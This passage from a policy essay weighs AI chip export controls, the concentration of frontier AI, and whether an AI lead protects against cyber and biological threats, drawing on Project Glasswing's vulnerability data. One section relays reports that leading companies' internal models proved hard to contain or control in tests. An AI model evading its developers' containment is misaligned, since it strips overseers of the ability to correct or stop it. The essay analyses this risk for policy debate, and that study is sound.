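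Officials had largely stopped applying the upper half of the test. Those responsible for the 2002 decision told GAO that they based the level on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses. By then 98% of the US Defense Department's computing needs fell at or below the limit, so a foreign military could buy enough power for nearly all the same work without a licence. A 2001 Energy Department study had concluded that an effective performance of just 10,000 Mtops would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found the official justification for the limit incomplete. By then the government had replaced Mtops with a new measure.

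Even after controls on a computer failed, not every country could do what the computer made possible. Engineers designed the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter, with a 958-Mtops supercomputer, but a country with a much better computer would still have needed the expertise in aerodynamics, the materials and the factories. Goodman and colleagues counted such know-how as a strategic asset in its own right. AI models weaken this second barrier because they can supply some of the know-how along with the computation.

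Enforcement was also difficult. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and investigators found an American machine at a Chinese military research institute. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 checks on computers in China. Buyers could also connect several weaker machines into a cluster. The State Department thought clustering made the controls hopeless, while a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was no substitute for a single powerful machine.

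Controls can also backfire by prompting a country to build its own machines, as happened in India. In 1986 India installed an American supercomputer under safeguards so strict that its own scientists could not use it. Indian institutes responded by building machines from processors that anyone could buy, and by 1995 they had installed more than 30 machines from one line, the Param, in India and abroad.

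This record looks better if the aim was to delay rivals. Goodman and colleagues found few cases of communist countries secretly acquiring and using powerful Western computers during the Cold War. They thought it worthwhile to make a rival spend more time and money even if the rival eventually succeeded. But the policy could not keep rivals from a particular use if a few years of progress would make ordinary computers powerful enough for it.

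### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

The computer limits were an example of a "sliding scale". In September 2022, Sullivan rejected that approach for advanced chips and favoured the largest possible lead. He said the sanctions on Russia had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and he took this as proof that export controls could actively weaken an opponent.

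Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A chip's score was its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence if they could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Because the limit stayed at 4,800 while American chips improved, the gap between the best American chips and those that could be sold to China without a licence grew every year. This made the fixed limit a way to widen the American lead in AI.

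Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, first responded with versions that exchanged data more slowly. Commerce restricted those chips too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only about 2,400 but had fast memory, so it was much better at running finished models than at training new ones.

The policy on the H20 changed several times in 2025. In April the government required a licence, which stopped sales. In July it reversed course, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the chip. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%.

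The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that decision into a rule in January. The default had been to refuse a licence for such chips, but officials would now judge each application for China on its merits if the chip scored below 21,000 and stayed under a limit on memory speed. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times as much as the H20. A laboratory in the United States had to test samples of each batch, and exporters had to show that the sales would not delay American customers' orders.

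The rule also caps total shipments of a chip to China at half the number sold to customers for use in the United States. If Americans had bought 600,000 H200s, China could have up to 300,000. Through legal sales, the United States would therefore have at least twice as many of that chip as China, plus all the better chips that China can't buy. The cap doesn't count chips that smugglers bring into China or that Chinese companies make.

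The stated aim is to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding that of the United States. This is much more modest than Sullivan's goal and close to the old sliding scale. The H200 belongs to a family of chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and American customers had already moved on to the next family, whose B200 scores about 36,000. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. China's government limited imports, apparently because it expected the same effects.

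Few H200s reached China at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed up to 100,000 per company, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China. That condition was hard to reconcile with the January rule, which still presumed that licenses would be refused for Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

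Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this family to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter. It also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing deal between the two governments.

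The Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips outside China in the same week. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had confirmed in May that exporters needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that somebody else owned. A new rule, in effect since 19 November, treats this remote access as an export. Data centres must check who owns and controls their customers, and existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence or cut off access.

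The November rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This partly revives the chip controls in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the government had neither enforced that rule since May 2025 nor replaced it. At the end of 2026, American policy is therefore stricter about third countries than it was a year earlier, and more permissive on paper about direct sales to China, although those sales have stopped.

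### Why scarce chips could protect a lead

Export controls could preserve a lead even though they can't stop methods from spreading to other countries, because a developer with more chips gets more out of the same method.

The most direct advantage is a larger training run. Suppose two developers know the same methods, one has *r* times as much effective compute as the other, and both multiply theirs by *G* each year. The smaller one reaches the larger one's current level after

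log *r* / log *G* years.

At the leaders' growth rate of a little over 11-fold a year, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months, and a hundredfold advantage about 23. The lead depends on the ratio between the two developers, so controls have to keep limiting the rival's growth to preserve the lead. Faster progress would also shorten it, and at 100-fold growth a year, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of only six months.

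Developers also need chips for experiments. Kumar and Manning assumed that only 30% to 40% of AI compute goes to training the models that companies release. Much of the rest goes to trying out ideas. A developer with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments of the same size, or the same number at a much larger scale. Larger experiments may matter because some methods may pay off mainly in large training runs, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found for the transformer. A developer with fewer chips could test such a method at too small a scale and wrongly reject it. The leader keeps this advantage only while its results stay secret, because other developers can skip the failed experiments once it publishes them.

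The third advantage is being able to run more copies of a model after training. Suppose each copy of a strong model needs eight chips. A country with 800,000 chips can run 100,000 copies, while one with 80,000 chips can run 10,000, even if it has stolen the same weights. The first country can therefore do ten times as much work in a week on tasks that divide into many separate parts, such as checking millions of programs for flaws.

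The 1995 test helps to show which dangers chip limits can affect. An operation that needs 100,000 copies requires far more chips than a smuggler could easily supply, so a chip limit can restrict it. A terrorist who wants advice on growing a virus needs only one copy, and the eight chips to run it are already easy to get. Johnson links the November rule to growing concern about AI's role in hacking and bioweapon design. Chip limits could reduce the scale of a government's hacking campaign but would do almost nothing to stop a lone terrorist.

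### Did the lead hold in 2026?

American developers still had the best models at the end of 2026, and Chinese models were months behind. Chinese open-weight models trailed by about four to seven months in hacking and probably by more in long engineering tasks. So the American lead held, if that means staying ahead by any useful amount.

The size of the gap suggests that the controls achieved less than Sullivan wanted. By the formula above, Chinese developers would lag by four to seven months if they had between a quarter and a half of the leaders' effective compute. Their shortage of chips is probably worse than that. They may have made up the difference with careful engineering, published research and training on the answers of American models. Comparing public models also understates the American lead, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

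The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is roughly a million chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would cover only about 80,000 chips. Both conversions are rough, but licensed sales can account for only a small part of the total.

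A million chips divided among many companies is a modest supply, given that American developers are building single sites that will draw a gigawatt or more. DeepSeek's text-only V4 is one sign of a shortage in China. Another is that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the November rule, by SemiAnalysis's count, which suggests that Chinese companies had been relying heavily on rented chips abroad.

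James reports that China's own chips have cornered its domestic market. A government that turns away better foreign chips gives up some progress now so that its own industry has customers. If the Chinese industry catches up, American controls will lose most of their effect, and they will have helped create the demand for Chinese chips. Without the controls, however, Chinese developers would have had far more compute in the meantime.

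The November rule may slow Chinese companies' paid services more than it slows open-weight models. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training at home and running their models overseas. A company that publishes its weights needs chips only for training, because the people who download the model supply their own. A shortage of chips for serving customers could even make publishing more attractive, since publishing lets a company win users it couldn't serve itself.

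No one can say how much of the American lead comes from chip controls, because American companies also have more money and employ many of the leading researchers. The controls have very likely added some months to the lead, which counts as success under a frontier-tracking policy. They have not stopped Chinese developers from publishing models with dangerous hacking skills.

### The case for concentration

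*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known case for keeping the strongest AI in a few hands. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons and proposes a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competition.

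Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect powerful states to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think a country close to succeeding would terrify its rivals, because it could then dominate them or might lose control of the system. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating to bombing data centres if necessary. Each government knows this, so none can safely race ahead.

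This deterrence only works among a few states that can watch each other and have something to lose. Terrorists have no data centres to threaten, so the second part of the strategy is to deny them dangerous AI. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, with licences, inspections and features that disable a chip if somebody moves it without permission. Companies would protect their weights from theft, train models to refuse dangerous requests and check the identity of customers who need sensitive help. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the United States and China could cooperate on this, as rivals have done over nuclear and biological weapons, because neither wants terrorists to have dangerous AI.

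The nonproliferation part sets fixed limits. A model that can help someone start a pandemic must stay out of terrorists' hands however good the best models become, so nobody should publish its weights. The third part, competition, tracks the frontier. Under it, the United States would make more of its own chips and use AI widely in its economy and armed forces to avoid falling behind.

*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes a monopoly on the most capable AI. It warns that an American project to reach superintelligence first would be hard to keep secret and would provoke the sabotage the paper describes. It proposes that a small group of powers restrain one another and jointly keep the most dangerous abilities from everyone else.

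The deterrence part requires each side to know roughly how close the others are. That is harder than counting missiles, because a breakthrough in algorithms leaves no visible trace and outsiders can't easily tell training from ordinary use. A government that underestimates a rival acts too late, while overestimating a rival might lead it to start a war over an ordinary data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects anyway, so they should agree in advance on what would trigger an attack and build data centres far from cities. These steps would make mistakes less deadly but wouldn't improve intelligence about a rival's algorithms.

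The fixed part has a more immediate problem because it depends on protecting weights, and the companies behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro published theirs. For the plan to work, China would have to restrain its own developers. Its draft export controls on AI hacking tools are a small step in that direction.

### A permanent division between haves and have-nots

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five countries as nuclear powers because they tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to build one. India has refused to join and calls the treaty discriminatory, since it makes a country's rights depend on an accident of timing. An agreement that reserved the best AI for those who had it first would invite the same complaint.

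Defenders of the treaty reply that countries without nuclear weapons benefit too, because their neighbours also go without. In return for forgoing these weapons, they may use peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. The leading AI countries could similarly offer others access to closed models and a share of the benefits for medicine and science.

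The bargain would be harder to strike for AI. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power stations, but the same AI model writes software, designs drugs and finds flaws in an enemy's networks. A country that accepted second place would give up economic growth along with military power. Access to a closed model is also easy to lose. When the American government imposed a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, customers worldwide lost access at once. This gives governments a good reason to prefer open-weight models, even slightly worse ones.

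A frontier-tracking line is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one way, because it lets everyone eventually have what the leaders have today. The treaty offered India no way to get even an older nuclear weapon, but India can download a model about as good as the best ones from last winter. Those behind the leaders stay behind, but their abilities keep improving, which makes the division easier to accept. However, the line gives no protection from abilities that are already dangerous, because everyone eventually gets those too.

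### Power in few companies or states

People who control much better AI than everyone else could use it to spy on opponents, break into their systems or replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. Scher and colleagues worry that one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. Keeping the best AI scarce increases this danger because it removes competitors who might have resisted.

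One reply is that a few developers are easier to watch than thousands. A government can put inspectors in five companies, require them to report what their models can do and punish them if they lie. This is a reasonable way to oversee the companies, but it also gives the government more power, and somebody has to watch the government. Rival states may deter each other from attacking abroad, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, but they have little reason to protect one another's citizens. Courts, legislatures and a free press would have to do that, and they would need people who understand what the models can do.

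Export controls let a few officials, under pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake, decide how scarce the best AI will be, and the history of these controls is not encouraging. GAO found that the 2002 increase in the export limit for computers began with a letter from an industry group and relied on the industry's own predictions. In 2026 Kessler, the official who told Congress that few H200s had reached China, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that officials may have mishandled a separate investigation into diverted chips, and that House Democrats are seeking records on it.

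Publishing weights would only partly solve the problem of concentrated power. Anyone could run the model, but those with the most chips could run by far the most copies and would still train the next one. Open weights still help people check a model for hidden flaws, and they prevent a single company from cutting off its users. Weaker open models may be enough for those purposes, so a policy could keep the strongest models closed without making everyone depend on them.

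### Danger from the leaders' own models

Keeping a model in few hands protects people from misuse by outsiders, but not from the model itself if it is dangerous. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

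If the AI company employees whose views Axios reports are right, the most dangerous AI in the world is already in very few hands. Their fears don't prove that a disaster is coming, and Axios doesn't publish the tests behind them. But their concern deserves weight because they know the models better than almost anyone else and have financial reasons to want them released.

The usual answer is that concentration still helps. Two companies can limit how many copies they run, share what they learn about failures and shut a model down. If a hundred developers had the same model, each would have to contain it, and a single mistake might be enough for a catastrophe. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 2% with two developers and 63% with a hundred. This is a good argument against publishing such a model, but it gives the two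 companies no reason to keep building stronger ones.

A lead could also give careful developers time. A company six months ahead of its rivals could spend three months on safety and still be first. Under its policy, for example, Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only if it believes it has a significant lead. But export controls protect a lead over China, and Anthropic's closest competitors are in the United States. A company six months ahead of Moonshot would have little room to slow down if it thought OpenAI was three weeks behind. To use the time for safety, the leading companies would have to slow down together, through an agreement or a law.

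Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would stop outsiders from misusing them or training on their answers, and it might lengthen the crossing lag. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A model that works on its developer's own code and research may be able to do more damage than one that answers customers' questions. Internal use would also leave the public unable to see directly how far ahead the companies were.

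## Does a lead at the frontier protect against weaker models that are already dangerous?

Letting dangerous capabilities spread some months after the leaders have them may be tolerable if the leaders' stronger models can protect everyone else. Toner describes the argument that GPT-6-level defences could stop GPT-5-level hacks, and that people could use a newer model's biomedical knowledge to produce vaccines against viruses engineered with an older one. If defence can't catch up, though, a lead only gives people time to prepare.

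### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

Military strategists use the term "offense-defense balance" for how much attackers and defenders must each invest to win. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to cybersecurity and asked what happens when both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarizes their finding as follows: extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides are investing little, and defenders when both are investing a lot.

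A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with probability *a*, and defenders find and fix each one with probability *d*. If the two searches are independent, attackers end up with 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) usable flaws on average. The table shows the result when both sides are equally good (*a* = *d*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that attackers can use |
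|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better tools for finding flaws at first give attackers more flaws to use, because defenders still miss many of them. Later, defenders find nearly all the flaws and few are left to use. A lead for defenders helps at every stage. If there are 100 flaws, both sides search independently, and attackers find half, attackers have on average 25 usable flaws when defenders also find half, but 5 when defenders find 90%.

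The model assumes that defenders fix whatever they find before anyone attacks, and that every program has a defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* questions the second assumption, focusing on "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new security technology. If attackers invest and these organisations don't, the attackers gain an advantage no matter how good the best defensive tools are.

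Defence doesn't catch up in every field. Pilz and colleagues report that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, with missiles likely to favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues add that when a field nears its performance ceiling and leads shrink, the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence.

### A danger with no defence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the worst case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagining that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home from common materials such as glass and metal. In that world, a government with thousands of far better bombs could not have protected its cities from one resident with a crude one. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually produce a capability that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely,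 unless governments become much better at preventing its use. He suggests that prevention could require surveillance of everyone and much stronger global governance.

The thought experiment shows that a lead can be useless, but not that it is useless against AI-assisted hacking or biology. Unlike a bomb that destroys a city at once, a virus takes weeks to spread, and people can slow it with masks and quarantine. A bad government could also do great harm with total surveillance. Still, the hypothesis is a serious problem for a policy that lets every capability spread eventually, because a single capability that a lead can't protect against would be enough for disaster. By the time anyone recognised it in a closed model, an open-weight model with the same capability might be only months away.

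### Using the time to prepare

In 2025 Toner argued that governments should use the crossing lag to prepare, rather than try to contain dangerous capabilities indefinitely. Against hacking, Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery from a major attack. Against biological weapons, Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease more widely, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. Most of these measures don't depend on having the best AI.

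This adaptation buffer can be longer than the crossing lag, because testers may see a capability coming before any model has it. If they give *W* months' warning and open models trail the closed frontier by *L* months, defenders have *W* + *L* months to prepare. A defence that takes *D* months to build is ready in time only if *D* is no more than *W* + *L*. Toner would lengthen *W* with better forecasts and *L* with limited efforts to delay the spread of new capabilities.

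Toner admits that the buffer could still be too short. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that case *W* and *L* would both be zero. Nobody is obliged to use the buffer either, and organisations that for years ignored security advice that was cheap to follow may ignore a warning about AI too.

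*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation into measures that avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and remedy the damage. In a ransomware attack, for example, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Police can arrest the gangs, companies can fix their software, and victims can recover their files from backups. The expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. Halving all three cuts the harm to an eighth, so no single measure has to be very effective.

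Even an eighth of the risk may still be unacceptable when one success could kill millions. Bernardi and colleagues also describe adaptation as a repeating three-step cycle, and its speed matters because closed models passed three successive danger levels in hacking between February and September 2026. If society needs a year to respond to each level, it has to prepare for several at once or fall further behind.

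The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that restricting AI to a few companies makes society brittle, because everyone then depends on those companies and on the restrictions never failing. They would put most defences where attacks arrive. For example, a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email filter can check the sender and the links.

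Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that AI controls would be harder to enforce than nuclear nonproliferation, because a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium. Nuclear nonproliferation still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that millions of separate organisations have to build resilience, and many lack both the money and the staff to do it. Resilience also works best when people can survive failures and learn from them. A company that recovers from ransomware usually improves its security, but a society can't safely learn about engineered pandemics this way. For such dangers, even a delay with serious drawbacks could be worthwhile if people use it to prepare.

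### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best test so far of whether defenders can turn a lead into protection. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 7 April because Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to the model. An open-weight model with comparable skill at building exploits followed in late August, so the defenders had a head start of almost five months over anyone relying on open models.

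In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were that serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

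Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and companies everywhere use in their products. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write patches.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for this open-source work. The table shows them for 2 November, almost seven months after the launch, and includes flaws of every severity.

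| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models have found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. In May they had patched a similar share of the serious ones, 14%. Anthropic had expected many more patches as reports neared the usual 90-day deadline for publishing a flaw, but new reports kept arriving several times faster than maintainers could patch the old ones. Anthropic also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only flaws already patched, so we can infer little from it about those still waiting.

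Critics at VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, put the number of fixes even lower, at 217, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Their number comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, while the 629 comes from the summary on the same website. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the two also disagreed in early September, at 202 and 421. Neither includes what partners fix in their own products, which companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch quietly, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*. The open-source figures are therefore a poor measure of the whole project, though they show well what happens where nobody pays for the repairs.

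The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed. But *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had assessed 34 of Anthropic's 45 reports by early November and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. False alarms take up time that maintainers could have spent on real flaws. Poireault also reports that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in the ledger are duplicates. Some of these may be flaws that others found first, and anyone who finds a flaw without a restricted model might be an attacker.

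The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) doubts that Mythos Preview gave defenders much of a lead, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he denies that it finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic partly agrees, since it says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws. It claims a bigger advantage for Mythos Preview in finding the subtlest flaws and in turning flaws into working attacks, and the independent exploit tests support the claim about attacks. But defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, so Mythos Preview's largest advantage, in producing working attacks, helped them least.

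### Why the head start ran out

Anthropic's models had found 26,153 possible open-source flaws by early September, just after the weights of the open model GLM-5.3 became public. If nine-tenths of these were real, the 421 patches made by then had fixed fewer than 2% of the real flaws. Most of the unpatched flaws are probably minor, and outside firms review the worst ones first. Even so, attackers gained a model that could build exploits while nearly all the known flaws were still unpatched.

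The backlog has grown since then. Between early September and early November, the models found another 11,813 possible flaws and maintainers patched 208, or one for every 57 found. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the flaws Anthropic has already reported.

In the model with 100 flaws, attackers would have 50 if there were no defenders. Defenders who find 90% of the flaws and fix all of those leave attackers with 5. If they fix only an eighth of what they find, attackers have 44, so the lead gives almost no protection.

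A patch protects only the people who install it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the credit-rating firm Moody's, exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits. GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox. A stronger model in defenders' hands can therefore increase the danger for anyone who updates slowly, because it produces more patches that a weaker model can turn into exploits.

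Defenders don't always need the strongest model to fix flaws quickly. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed in the whole Glasswing programme by November. Anthropic explains that the companies were mostly repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

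In response, Anthropic promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to steadily move its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. This removes the wait for outside reviewers but gives more work to maintainers, who were already the bottleneck.

### What attackers did with cheap open models

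Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC found that attackers were using software designed for testing a client's defences, which lets AI agents probe a network. They ran it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

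The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, so they could find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection within minutes. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The agents were also easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier.

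Earlier in November, officials had said that they saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both can be true if attackers mostly use old weaknesses. VulnCheck's figures support this explanation, since attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but attackers who can get in through old weaknesses have no reason to use sophisticated exploits.

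The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, but the timing is only weak evidence that the release contributed to it. The attack software was spreading at the same time, and the illegal resellers may have been selling access to closed models. The attacks were also simple enough that an older open model might have been enough for many of them.

This evidence counts against both designs. A fixed line set at OpenAI's Critical level or at Mythos Preview's exploit-building skill would not have stopped these attacks, because they needed neither. The leaders' better models didn't stop them either. Routine security that doesn't depend on who has the best AI would have worked, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, closing unused connections and installing updates.

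Defenders also can't use AI as freely as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises a September post by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that explains why. An attacking agent gets immediate feedback on whether its exploit worked, while a defending agent often gets no such feedback and acts on systems that people are using. A bad patch could cut off all of a company's remote workers, so a person has to approve each step and take responsibility for it. Chismon expects attackers to gain more from AI in the short term and considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem.

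Defenders may soon need to patch much faster. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute has built. The test contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. If open models catch up in four to seven months, as they have at other levels, organisations that now take three months to patch will have until sometime between April and July 2027 to cut that to hours.

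### Why biology takes longer

In biology, the slow steps are physical, and a better model does little to speed them up. The COVID-19 vaccines show this, even though companies developed them faster than any earlier vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, but the first volunteer didn't receive a dose until March. Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, almost 11 months after the genome was published. About half the world's people were fully vaccinated by early 2022.

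Designing the Covid-19 vaccine took two of the about 325 days to authorisation, so an AI that could design a perfect vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of that time. AI could help more by choosing a candidate that is likelier to pass its trials or by improving a factory's output. But trials would still take time, because volunteers' immune systems have to respond and enough volunteers have to be exposed to the virus. The World Health Organization preliminarily estimated that the pandemic caused at least 3 million excess deaths in 2020, nearly all of them before any vaccine was widely available.

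The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time from recognising a new threat to having a vaccine ready for authorisation to 100 days. That would be a huge improvement, but an outbreak can grow a lot in that time. If cases double every three days, as they did in many places in early 2020, they double 33 times in 100 days, enough in principle to turn one case into more than 8 billion. Real epidemics slow down long before that, partly because people avoid each other, but other defences would still have to contain the outbreak until the vaccine arrived.

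Developers also can't finish a vaccine during the adaptation buffer if they don't know which pathogen an attacker will choose. They can prepare factories and trial plans, and work on vaccines against whole families of viruses. But most of the 11 months, or the 100 days, would still come after an attack, so a crossing lag of several months doesn't shorten that wait.

Masks and disease monitoring are better uses of a buffer because they work against many pathogens and nobody has to guess which one is coming. In early 2020, the US government's stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirator masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. The manufacturer 3M had by then doubled its worldwide output to nearly 100 million a month, but at that rate it would need almost three years to make 3.5 billion. More manufacturers would shorten this, as would reusable masks, each of which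 can replace hundreds of disposable ones. If cases double every three days, monitoring that detects an outbreak ten days sooner leaves about a tenth as many cases to contain.

Suppose a country needed 35 months to stockpile enough masks. Open-weight models probably take three to 13 months to match the written biological knowledge of the closed model that first worried Anthropic. To have the masks by then, the country would have to start 22 to 32 months before the closed model existed. For specialised biological models that researchers publish at once, it would have to start the full 35 months ahead.

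Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun. A country that started filling its stockpile that April, at 3M's rate, would finish in about March 2028, but an open model had probably matched the closed one by June 2026 at the latest. The delay may not matter, because novices still struggle in the laboratory even with a model's help. In that case, the difficulty of the work, rather than the lead or the buffer, will have protected people.

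Defensive research can also help attackers. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A model that predicts how a virus will evade immunity would help both vaccine designers and someone who wants a virus that evades vaccines. The leaders can keep such a model closed for a while, but defenders need most of that time to turn its predictions into products.

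### When a lead protects

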